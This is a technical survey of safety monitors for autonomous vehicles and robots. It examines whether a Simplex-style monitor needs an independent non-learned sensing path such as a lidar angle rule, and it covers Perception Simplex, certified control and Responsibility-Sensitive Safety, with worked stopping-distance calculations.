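# Independent non-learned sensing for safety monitors in autonomous vehicles and robots

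## How monitors, switches and emergency stops depend on sensing

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots work among people, and the software that drives them is usually too complex for anyone to prove correct. Engineers therefore often add a safety monitor, a smaller component that checks whether the main controller's next action is safe and can block or replace it, typically by stopping the machine. The monitor needs information about the surroundings, which often comes from learned perception, software that interprets sensor data with a model trained on examples, usually a neural network. If the main controller relies on the same software, both can miss the same obstacle. This raises the question of whether a monitor needs a non-learned sensing path, meaning a sensor and its processing whose output follows from physics and fixed rules, without a trained model.

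### From the sensor to the brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting. A safety monitor adds two steps between planning and acting, a check and a switch. Cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging) produce raw readings, which perception software turns into a description of the scene. The description includes the position, speed and acceleration of each vehicle and pedestrian, as well as lanes, traffic lights and stray objects such as a mattress on the road. The main controller plans a path from that description. The monitor tests the proposed action against a safety rule, and the switch then sends the brakes and steering either the main controller's command or that of a simpler fallback.

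*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety monitor on a small rover that drives itself along a laboratory corridor. Fixed software discards all lidar points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. A neural network uses these distances to set the rover's speed and turning rate. The monitor compares the same three distances with preset zones around the rover. It caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a human operator acknowledges the stop. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop came within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.

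On this rover, the learned part is the controller. The rover computes distances by arithmetic on lidar returns and uses its camera only to find a printed code at the end of the course. A car in city traffic needs more than three distances, and there the learned part is perception, the stage before control.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction but doesn't measure distance, so software has to work out from the image what objects are present and how far away they are. Two cameras side by side allow a geometric estimate of distance, but Nesti and colleagues note that even stereo vision gives larger distance errors than lidar, and that lighting and perspective disturb images further. Recognising a pedestrian in an image is harder still, and engineers train networks to do it because no one has managed to write a short, explicit rule for it.

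Lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time their reflections take to return. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that each reading is direct physical evidence of an uninterrupted line from the unit to the point of reflection. A fixed rule can use the raw readings, for instance by braking when enough of them fall within a critical distance. But snowflakes also reflect light, and software that distinguishes snow from obstacles is more complicated and harder to verify than software that only measures distance.

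Radar measures distance from the echo of radio waves, and the echo's frequency shift gives the closing speed directly. It measures an object's direction less precisely than lidar does. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking that uses radar to detect when the car in front is dangerously close. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound pulse and work over a few metres, which is enough for parking or for a slow robot. The simplest of these sensors is the contact bumper, a switch or pressure strip that closes when it touches something. It gives no advance warning, so it protects people only if the machine is slow and light enough to stop before the contact does harm.

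Learned processing can be applied to the measurements from almost any of these sensors. The same lidar can feed both a neural object detector and a fixed distance threshold. Choosing lidar over cameras therefore does not by itself make a sensing path non-learned, because that depends on everything between the sensor and the monitor.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

Machinery engineers distinguish emergency stops from protective stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, to avert danger. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, calls the automatic kind a safeguard stop and lists light curtains and safety scanners among its typical triggers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, requires at least one emergency stop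 function and, as the OPC Foundation summarises it, at least one protective stop function to which external protective devices can connect. *Robot stopping functions*, a page from a robot safety manual on ManualsLib, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and no substitute for safeguarding. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger in time, whereas a protective stop relies on a device to detect it. Driving researchers often call any automatic hard braking an emergency stop, though in machinery terms it is a protective stop.

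Safety standards use integrity levels to grade how dependable such a function must be. Machinery standards use SIL (safety integrity level) or PL (performance level), and the automotive standard ISO 26262 uses ASIL. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a table for one robot, lists the emergency stop at SIL 3, with a dangerous failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, and the protective stop at SIL 2, with a rate of about 18 in 100 million per hour. According to the table, the connected protective device triggers the protective stop when it activates. The protective stop's failure rate therefore appears to cover what the robot does after a device has detected someone, and to exclude the chance that the device misses the person.

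### The Simplex architecture

Most designs that pair an unverified controller with a monitor descend from the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes its original purpose, which was to let factories and defence systems upgrade control software while it was running, without risking the plant on a faulty upgrade. The demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. Audience members could rewrite the controller on the spot, with any bugs they liked, and the pole was supposed to stay up.

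The design pairs a capable controller that is too complex to verify with a simple, exhaustively checked one that performs less well. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still take over and bring the system back to safety.

The recovery region defines "could still rescue" exactly. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The recovery region is a set of admissible states that the system stays within once the simple controller takes over in any of them. Because of inertia, some admissible states lie outside this region. For example, a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 15 m/s has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

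Before a command from the complex controller takes effect, the decision module checks whether the resulting state would still lie in the recovery region. If not, it switches controllers. A common shortcut is to shrink the region by a margin equal to the state's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. The module then switches as soon as the current state leaves the smaller region. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s and checking ten times a second, the margin adds 1.5 metres to the required gap.

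The decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, a policy Sha describes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The module therefore never has to judge whether a command is good. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the envelope that the secondary one can handle. The fallback can be simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft whose safety controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

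Switching back also needs a rule, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the system stays with the simple controller long enough to stabilise. Nesti and colleagues, who also controlled a pendulum, used an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of their estimated recovery region. The simple controller takes over at 1 and hands back control only when the index falls below 0.1. Much current work goes into computing the recovery region, because the way designers characterise it limits the switching logic they can derive (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026).

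### A correct rule and a wrong state

All of this assumes that the decision module has the true state. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi stated this assumption in 1995: "We assume that the plant states are observable and controllable." The assumption is easy to meet for a pendulum. Nesti and colleagues used a rig whose state consists of two angles and their rates of change, and position encoders measure both angles directly. For a car, the relevant state includes the positions of pedestrians, which encoders can't measure.

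Simplex therefore protects against less than it may seem to. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design guards the plant only against faults in the complex controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version for drones in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. Jackson and colleagues explain what this means for cars. Only the controller has a verified counterpart. The conversion of raw sensor data into controller inputs happens outside the safety controller, so it belongs to the trusted base, the part of the system that has to work for the safety argument to hold. Duplicating the sensors does not change this. The 1995 report let each controller sample the plant for itself, but two samples of one perception output contain the same error.

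Sha's research group ran into the problem. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a laboratory testbed where a vision system located small cars and a navigation system steered them. Unreliable sensor input could produce flawed estimates of the cars' positions, and the cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw's redesign raised correct location reports to at least 99% in trials and attached a confidence value to each report, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. This approach is sensible when confidence falls with accuracy, but it does not protect against a wrong report with high confidence.

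A small calculation makes the gap plain. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), needs 0.5 seconds before its brakes act, and then slows at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ m}.$$

A pedestrian stands in the lane 40 metres ahead. If perception detects her, the monitor compares the gap with the 26.25-metre minimum, lets the car continue, and orders braking before the gap falls below that minimum. If perception misses her, the list of objects in the lane is empty. The monitor takes its input from that list, so it computes an unlimited gap and approves the action at every check, even though its rule and arithmetic are correct.

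If perception detects her only at 15 metres, the car covers half that distance during the delay and has 7.5 metres left to brake. It hits her at about 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h. More cautious settings would not have prevented this. Assuming a full second of delay and braking of only 4 m/s² raises the required distance to about 43 metres, but the check still passes because the monitor treats the available distance as unlimited until perception detects her.

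Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in the 2017 paper, is the best-known distance rule with this dependence. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes its original role as a safety seal for a self-driving car's decision making. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right),$$

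where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, $b_r$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_f$ is the hardest the front car can be expected to brake. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration the formula reduces to the 26.25 metres above; allowing 2 m/s² of acceleration during the response raises it to about 29. For a standing pedestrian who might start to walk, the authors' example parameters add another 50 centimetres.

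It follows by induction from this definition that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car ahead, provided the lead car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. The proof applies to actual distances, but the software has only the distances that perception reports. RSS requires a proper response to every road user the car observes, and caution about places hidden from view. If perception misses a pedestrian in plain sight, neither requirement protects her, because the software treats her patch of road as visible and empty.

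Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list missed objects among the errors a sensing system can make, treat sensing as a separate problem from planning, and propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any one object. The safety of the whole system therefore also depends on a claim about perception, which the distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) cannot establish. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify that claim. They argue that RSS can avoid needless braking and still cover a wide range of hazards because it uses the car's full perception, which is too complex to check.

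Engineers have taken three positions on whether a safety monitor needs non-learned sensing. The first is that the monitor needs at least one sensing path that contains no trained model and is assured independently of the main system, as in the Perception Simplex design. The second is that the monitor may check or use learned outputs, as in certified control, where the main controller must give the monitor signed sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe. The third is that learned perception, given enough data, testing and redundancy, can support the safety argument without any non-learned path.

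## The case for a sensing path without learned components

Engineers who want the monitor to have a non-learned sensing path argue roughly as follows:

1. A monitor can catch only the hazards that appear in its input.
2. If the monitor and the main controller share an input, an obstacle missing from that input defeats both.
3. Nobody can verify a trained perception network against a full specification, because nobody has such a specification.
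4. Engineers can analyse a simple detector with a narrow task closely enough to state which obstacles it will find.

They conclude that the monitor should receive at least one input from a simple detector of this sort, whatever else it uses.

The first two premises generalise the missed-pedestrian example, in which the monitor applied a correct rule to a wrong state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that most autonomous systems cannot obtain their state directly, so the problem extends beyond cars.

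Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, point out that running copies of the same software on several computers protects against a broken computer but leaves every copy with the same design faults. They favour functional redundancy, in which two different systems do the same job. For example, satellite and inertial navigation both give a position. However, a monitor that shares the learned input can still catch planning mistakes, such as driving too close to a car that perception reported correctly, so the argument supports adding a non-learned sensing path but gives no reason to remove the learned one.

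Bansal and colleagues also looked at fatal crashes to see whether missed obstacles matter in practice, and found four with public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle failed to detect something large in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Four crashes are too few to give a rate, but they show that this type of error occurs in fatal crashes. Bansal and colleagues warn that their table records how each system responded, which may not be what caused the crash.

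### Why a network is hard to verify

The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that nobody can verify a trained network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls object-detection networks "inherently unverifiable", but the evidence it cites is narrower. Verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so every known method can need exponentially more time as the network grows, and existing tools cover only small sets of inputs. Neither fact proves that networks will remain unverifiable, because these are limits on current methods and NP-completeness describes the hardest cases.

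The missing specification is a deeper problem. A verification tool needs a property to check, such as that no small change in brightness alters the label of one particular image. For safety, the network must report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one, but nobody can write "the image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Such a condition would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary. Developers instead use labelled examples, from which the network learns correlations between images and labels. With a fixed rule, an engineer can trace how each input leads to the result.

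A fixed rule can also have a specification that people outside the field understand. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a lidar detector that finds every obstacle whose height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy

$$y \ge ax + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor. Suppose a safety standard requires cars to detect everything at least 10 cm high, and a road rule requires all vehicles and structures on the road to be taller than that. Engineers can then calculate how far away the lidar is sure to find a 10 cm obstacle, and from the car's brakes how fast it may drive. A regulator could read, question and enforce each step.

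Such a detector can't tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so the case for it depends on whether a monitor needs to make that distinction. It also depends on the physical assumptions behind the proof, such as clear air. Analysis moves the uncertainty from the software to the surroundings, where engineers can at least measure it.

### Non-learned, independently assured and separate

The phrase "independent non-learned sensing" combines three properties, and a path can have any of them without the others. A path is non-learned if it contains no trained model. It is independently assured if someone has shown how dependable it is without relying on the evidence for the main system. It has a distinct failure domain if no single cause can make both it and the main controller's perception fail or give wrong output.

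The laboratory rover of Nesti and colleagues uses non-learned sensing, but its monitor and neural controller can fail together because both rely on the same three distances from one lidar. If mud covers the lidar's window, or a bug in the software that computes the distances discards a low box, both get the same wrong values. Nesti and colleagues recorded no misses in their experiments. They argue that a miss would typically require a sensor malfunction or a deliberate attack on the sensor, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults, which their study does not cover.

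*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a perception system whose main path uses several redundant learned models and excludes any model whose output is inconsistent with the others. This prevents one faulty model from causing the path to fail, but comparing outputs cannot detect an error when all the models make the same one. The design therefore adds a fallback path that uses simpler, deterministic algorithms.

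A sensing path without trained models can still be unreliable. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents a monitor that uses the planned trajectory and raw scans from a single lidar to decide at each scan whether the car must brake. It looks for obstacles only within a region around the planned trajectory. On a tight turn, a badly shaped region can be too narrow along the outer edge, so an obstacle enters it only when the car is too close to stop. Of the three regions compared, only the one that follows the curve of the trajectory detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented a collision in every tested case. The other two also follow fixed geometric rules, but each missed an obstacle or failed to prevent a collision at least once.

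Of the three properties, only the distinct failure domain stops a single cause from making both channels miss the same hazard. Assurance determines how much anyone may rely on the second channel. Having no learned components matters mostly because it makes the second channel easier to assure.

### What has to be separate

Two channels are separate only to the extent that they share nothing that a single cause could affect. The table lists the items designers have to consider.

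| If the channels share | One cause can affect both, for example |
|---|---|
| Physical principle | Fog that weakens every lidar on the vehicle |
| Sensor unit | A dirty window or a failed laser |
| Mounting | A knock that tilts the bracket |
| Power | A blown fuse or a dip in voltage |
| Clock | A timing error that makes old readings look current |
| Computer | An overheated chip or exhausted memory |
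| Software | The same bug in a driver, operating system or library |

Some of these failures are easy to handle. If a fuse blows, the readings stop, and the monitor can respond by stopping the vehicle. A tilted bracket is worse because the readings keep coming and look plausible. A one-degree tilt shifts a beam by 35 cm at 20 metres, enough to send it over a low obstacle.

Complete separation requires extra space, weight and power, so Nesti and colleagues ran the learned software and the safety software on a single chip. They separated the two with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. On the rover, each side has two processor cores, its own memory and its own network and USB ports. Only the side that runs the neural network has internet access. The two sides exchange data through two one-way buffers. The safety software uses a timer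 when it reads the network's commands, so a stalled network cannot hold up the monitor. On the pendulum rig, the monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived, and switches to the simple controller if it hasn't. More than 99% of 10,000 round trips between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less.

To test the arrangement, the researchers let an outside user double the network's speed commands through the side of the system with internet access. The network could then command 2 m/s, twice its normal maximum. The monitor still limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover finished its course of about 20 metres without a collision or a safety stop. The researchers acknowledge that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The user changed one number through a channel built for the purpose, so the experiment tested the speed caps more than the isolation. Three of the researchers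 have positions and equity in the company that makes the hypervisor.

The two sides still share the chip, its power supply and the lidar. On the rover, both also run the same versions of the Ubuntu operating system and ROS 2, a common robotics framework, so a bug in either exists on both sides. The pendulum rig reduced this risk by running a small real-time operating system on the safety side and Linux on the other. Separate computing stops a crash or an intrusion in the learned software from spreading to the monitor, but it does not protect the monitor from errors in the sensor data.

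### Why a braking monitor can ignore what an obstacle is

Perception Simplex is the most developed attempt to give the monitor perception that has itself been analysed. It comes mainly from the University of Illinois, and its authors include Lui Sha, who developed the original Simplex architecture. A peer-reviewed version, *Perception simplex* (2024), appeared in a software testing journal. The design has a mission layer, which drives the car, and a safety layer, which looks for obstacles the mission layer has missed and intervenes only when a miss is dangerous. The implementation uses Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, as the mission layer.

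The authors first argue that the safety layer does not need to classify anything. Suppose the car moves on a plane $X$ towards a destination, and obstacle $i$ occupies the area $O_i$. A trip succeeds if the car arrives in time and was outside every obstacle at each earlier step. But being outside every obstacle is the same as being outside their combined area:

$$\bigcap_i (X \setminus O_i) = X \setminus \bigcup_i O_i.$$

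The right-hand side contains only the total occupied area, so whether the car hits something doesn't depend on where one object ends and the next begins, or on what any of them is. The Tempe crash illustrates the advantage. The car's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, whereas a detector that only reports whether something is there doesn't assign labels.

This argument is complete for stationary obstacles. When obstacles move, the areas they occupy change, and the software can predict an obstacle's position more easily if it knows that the obstacle is, say, a cyclist. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification helps with prediction and with planning manoeuvres, and claim only that collision avoidance can do without it. Instead of classifying an obstacle, they assume the worst case, which is the whole region it could reach given its position, speed and greatest possible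 acceleration. If the software can't measure the speed reliably, it has to assume a high one.

They then simplify the detector's task further. For each obstacle, the detector must report the distance to the nearest point and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. Overestimating the distance can be fatal, so the design needs a firm limit on that error, while underestimating it makes the car slower than necessary but causes no direct collision. Height matters only for things that hang entirely above the car, such as overhead signs. If a wall completely hides a vehicle, detecting the wall is enough, because the car can't reach the vehicle without first hitting the wall.

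### Finding obstacles from lidar angles

The detector is Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss. Its central step is ground removal, which separates lidar returns from the road and returns from obstacles. If this step misses an obstacle, it has misclassified points on the obstacle as road.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed downward angle. At every step of the rotation they produce a column of returns, which the algorithm works through from the bottom up. For each pair of neighbouring returns, it calculates how steeply the line joining them rises:

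$$\alpha_r = \arctan \frac{|R_{r-1}\sin\xi_{r-1} - R_r\sin\xi_r|}{|R_{r-1}\cos\xi_{r-1} - R_r\cos\xi_r|},$$

where $R_r$ is the measured distance for laser $r$ and $\xi_r$ is its downward angle. The top of the fraction is the difference in height between the two points and the bottom is the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road the line is level and the angle is zero. On the back of a truck it is vertical. The algorithm takes the lowest return to be road. If the angle then changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, it marks the point as an obstacle, along with everything above it in that column.

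A calculation for the main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, shows what this rule can find. The lidar sits 2.184 metres above the road and has 64 lasers spread over 20 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.3 degrees apart. Suppose an upright obstacle stands 20 metres ahead. A beam angled 6.4 degrees down reaches the road at 19.5 metres, and the next, at 6.1 degrees, hits the obstacle 5 cm above the ground. The line between those two points rises at only about 5 degrees, so the algorithm still counts the second point as road. The next beam, at 5.8 degrees, hits the obstacle 15 cm up, directly above the previous point. The angle jumps by 85 degrees, and the algorithm marks an obstacle. With these beam angles, it finds anything at least 15 cm high at 20 metres but would miss a 10 cm block.

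Bansal and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let $H$ be the height of the lidar, and let $h_r(x) = H - x\tan\xi_r$ be the height at which beam $r$ crosses distance $x$. If $r$ is the lowest beam that reaches an upright obstacle, the algorithm detects an obstacle of height $y$ in exactly two cases. In the first, a second beam also strikes it:

$$y \ge h_{r+1}(x).$$

In the second, only one beam strikes it, but the rise from the last road point is steep enough:

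$$h_r(x) \le y < h_{r+1}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \arctan\frac{h_r(x)}{\left|x - H/\tan\xi_{r-1}\right|} > \alpha_{th},$$

where $\alpha_{th}$ is the threshold. The proof for two beams is short. If the line up to the first obstacle point rises at angle $\alpha$, the next change of angle is $90^\circ - \alpha$. One of those two numbers must be at least 45 degrees, which is well above the threshold.

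The smallest detectable height goes up and down with distance because the beams are discrete. The detectability model therefore uses a straight line that never falls below the exact curve, which gives the simple form $y \ge ax + b$. Extended versions cover sloping obstacles, obstacles with a gap beneath them (such as a car, with 27 cm of clearance), roads that change gradient and small errors in measured distance. For the Waymo lidar, the exact curves stay below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres.

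### From a missed obstacle to the brakes

Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer checks whether the mission layer's detections cover each obstacle on its own list. If an obstacle isn't covered, the safety layer brakes if the region the obstacle could reach overlaps the car's planned path within the time the car needs to stop. Separately, it caps the car's speed so that braking at that point will be early enough.

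This logic makes the design less intrusive than a monitor that brakes for every lidar obstacle near the path, but narrower. In the paper's example, a deer jumps in front of the car and the mission layer misses it, so the safety layer brakes. As soon as the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot judge that. It guards against only one fault, an obstacle missing from the list, and leaves every decision about listed obstacles to the mission layer.

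### How fast the car may drive

The speed cap follows from the same stopping-distance sum as in the pedestrian example, now with speed $v$, delay $L$ and deceleration $a$ as variables. If $D$ is the distance at which the safety layer is sure to have found the obstacle, less a safety margin, the car stops in time when

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D.$$

At the limit this becomes $v^2 + 2aLv - 2aD = 0$, and the positive solution is

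$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

Bansal and colleagues simulated $a = 7.5$ m/s², $L = 0.01$ s and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, roughly the height of the back of a saloon car. They obtained a speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that $D$ is about 21 metres. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are so far apart that it can reliably detect an obstacle this low only within the first fifth of that range.

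The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. The authors' own measurements put the safety layer's average computing time at about 8 milliseconds, but the worst cases were 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 for the fault check. With a total of 48 milliseconds the limit falls to 17.4 m/s. A lidar that scans ten times a second can add another 100 milliseconds before the obstacle even appears in the data, which brings the limit to about 16.7 m/s. Real brakes also take time to act. With a total delay of half a second the formula gives

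$$\sqrt{(7.5 \times 0.5)^2 + 2 \times 7.5 \times 21.1} - 7.5 \times 0.5 \approx 14.4 \text{ m/s},$$

or 52 km/h. The guarantee survives a realistic delay, at the cost of about a fifth of the speed.

The choice of lidar affects the allowed speed more than the delay does. If a denser sensor is certain to detect the obstacle at 75 metres, as the Waymo lidar is for anything half a metre high, the same formula allows about 30 m/s, which is motorway speed, even with the half-second delay. The assumed obstacle height matters too, because a speed limit based on objects 0.75 metres high doesn't cover a person lying on the road.

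### What the tests found

Bansal and colleagues first ran the detector on real recordings, using 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from the 202 in the validation part of the Waymo dataset. These scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once per frame. The researchers removed obstacles too close for the main lidar's lowest beam to strike the road in front of them, leaving 93,030, and then those that posed no risk of collision, leaving 7,565. A detection counted if it covered at least 75% of the obstacle as seen from the car and did not overstate the distance by more than 10 cm plus 5%.

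The automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 and left 163 candidate misses, which were all inspected by eye. In 153 cases the label was judged to be at fault, because the box in the dataset was visibly larger than the obstacle or offset from it. The other 10 were consecutive frames of a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. No misses remained after this review.

This is a good result for a rule that has no training data, but the 7,565 detections are far from independent, because a vehicle that stays in view for several seconds is counted many times. The effective sample size is closer to 16, the number of scenes. If one in six clear-weather scenes contained a real miss, a random sample of 16 would still contain none about one time in 20. The people who reviewed the candidates had also designed the test and knew which answer favoured their method. Most of the labelled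 obstacles were vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, nearly all much taller than the half-metre bound, so the test provides little evidence about low objects near the limit of the model.

The allowed distance error at 21 metres is about 1.15 metres, but the safety margin in the speed calculation is 10 cm. Reserving the larger amount would lower the speed limit from 17.7 to about 17.3 m/s. A guarantee should account for this difference, even though it is small.

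The second test was a simulation in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. The starting speed ranged from 5 to 40 m/s and the distance from 10 to 100 metres. Each combination ran ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In one configuration, the mission layer drove alone. In another, it failed at the start and the car braked at once, which gives the best possible braking result. In the third, misses were injected into the mission layer's detections, and the safety layer had to respond.

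Only this third configuration tests the claim, in 800 runs. Of these, 300 started at 5, 10 or 15 m/s, below the speed limit of 17.71 m/s, and their outcomes matched those with immediate braking. That is a strong result for the switching logic, but the car could not avoid every collision. At 15 m/s it needs 15 metres to stop, so a vehicle 10 metres ahead is already too close. Above the limit, the car with injected faults collided more often than the car that braked immediately, but still stopped safely in some runs. This was partly because the lidar can detect obstacles beyond the guaranteed distance and partly because false alarms made the car brake early.

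In the simulation, the safety layer reacts in time when the learned detector misses a car that the lidar can detect. The misses were created by hand, so the simulation doesn't show how often the lidar rule would detect what a real network misses.

They also compared normal driving with and without the safety layer, in a run where the other vehicle stood in the next lane. The safety layer caused some extra braking, most noticeably about two seconds in, when it had detected the vehicle and the mission layer had not. One low-speed run gives little idea of how the system would behave in traffic. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) concede in *Synergistic Simplex*, a later paper from the same group, that the design can substantially reduce performance even when the learned software has no faults. They propose letting the safety layer use some learned outputs.

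### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem on safe speed covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car. It does not cover an oncoming car. It also does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, because the lidar first detects her when she is already well inside the stopping distance. In both cases the safety layer would brake and reduce the force of the impact, but it is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

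The detectability model also assumes that every beam that hits a solid object within range returns strongly enough for the lidar to record it. Rain, dust, smoke and fog violate this assumption, and Bansal and colleagues account for them by shortening the assumed range, which lowers the permitted speed. Highly reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces violate it even in clear air, and adjusting for weather does not help with them. A mirror-like surface can deflect the beam and a pane of glass can let it through, leaving no point on the obstacle for the angle rule to use.

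An obstacle must also be wide enough for at least one column of beams to strike it. For the Waymo lidar this means about 17 cm at 75 metres, which is rarely a problem. The simulated lidar takes a reading only once per degree, so at 21 metres the guarantee holds only for obstacles at least about 37 cm wide. A lamp post or a small child seen from the side is narrower than that. The simulation did not test this limit because its obstacle was a car.

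The proof and the detectability model also don't cover the last steps of the algorithm, in which Depth Clustering groups the points left after ground removal into objects and filters out noise. Both steps follow fixed rules, but a noise filter could in principle delete the few points that a small obstacle produces. The Waymo test included these steps, so there is some evidence that they work, but it comes from testing, the same type of evidence that developers offer for neural networks.

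### One lidar for both layers

Perception Simplex gives the safety layer a different algorithm from the mission layer's but doesn't require a different sensor. Under the theorem, a car's main lidar may feed both the learned detector and the angle rule. If the network overlooks a truck that is plainly visible in the lidar data, the angle rule can still find it, and this is the failure Perception Simplex was designed to address. But if the lidar has a dirty window, a loose bracket or a corrupted timestamp, both layers work from the same bad data.

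The proof doesn't cover this weakness because it assumes that the beams return correctly. A second lidar with its own mounting and power supply would remove the dependence on a single unit, though fog would still affect both. Radar or another type of sensor would also remove the dependence on a single physical principle. Bansal and colleagues leave such combinations to future work, and each new type of sensor would need its own detectability model because the theorem about angles applies only to lidar.

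## The case for letting the monitor check or use learned outputs

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simple perception system, as Perception Simplex does, but rejected the idea. They argue that a monitor must be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, and that simple perception cannot provide all three properties together. A verifiable monitor is small enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the main controller's action is dangerous. A sensitive monitor prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, rather than only making them less severe.

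A monitor can have any two of these three properties. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. One that uses the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive, but it is too complex to verify.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a monitor that brakes when more than a set share of lidar returns come from within a critical distance. With a 10% threshold, it overlooks a motorcycle that blocks fewer than a tenth of the beams. With a 90% threshold, they write, it would probably brake for falling snow on an empty road. Taken literally, this is backwards, because snow would rarely reflect nine beams in ten. A monitor with that threshold would almost never brake and would miss most cars too. They may have meant that 90% of the beams must be clear before the car can proceed, which is equivalent to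 the 10% threshold.

No threshold works if snow reflects more beams than the smallest obstacle that matters. Suppose a motorcycle blocks 6% of the beams and a snowfall reflects 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor misses the motorcycle on a clear day and stops the car on an empty road in snow. Lowering the threshold to 5% lets it detect the motorcycle but makes it brake for even lighter snow, while raising it to 20% makes it ignore the snow but also miss obstacles three times the size of the motorcycle. The monitor would need to tell scattered flakes from a solid object, and engineers would then have to verify the software that does so.

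This argument rests on an example, so it doesn't prove that no verifiable filter exists. A 2020 version by Jackson and colleagues states that conventional monitors fail to satisfy all three properties, but the introduction to the 2021 version says only that they are unlikely to satisfy all three. Perception Simplex is a partial counterexample because its detector has a proof for solid obstacles, but the proof doesn't cover filtering out snow.

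The alternative would be to verify the full perception system, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned pipelines as infeasible. It recommends run-time checks as a practical complement to design-time evidence.

### Checking evidence instead of interpreting the scene

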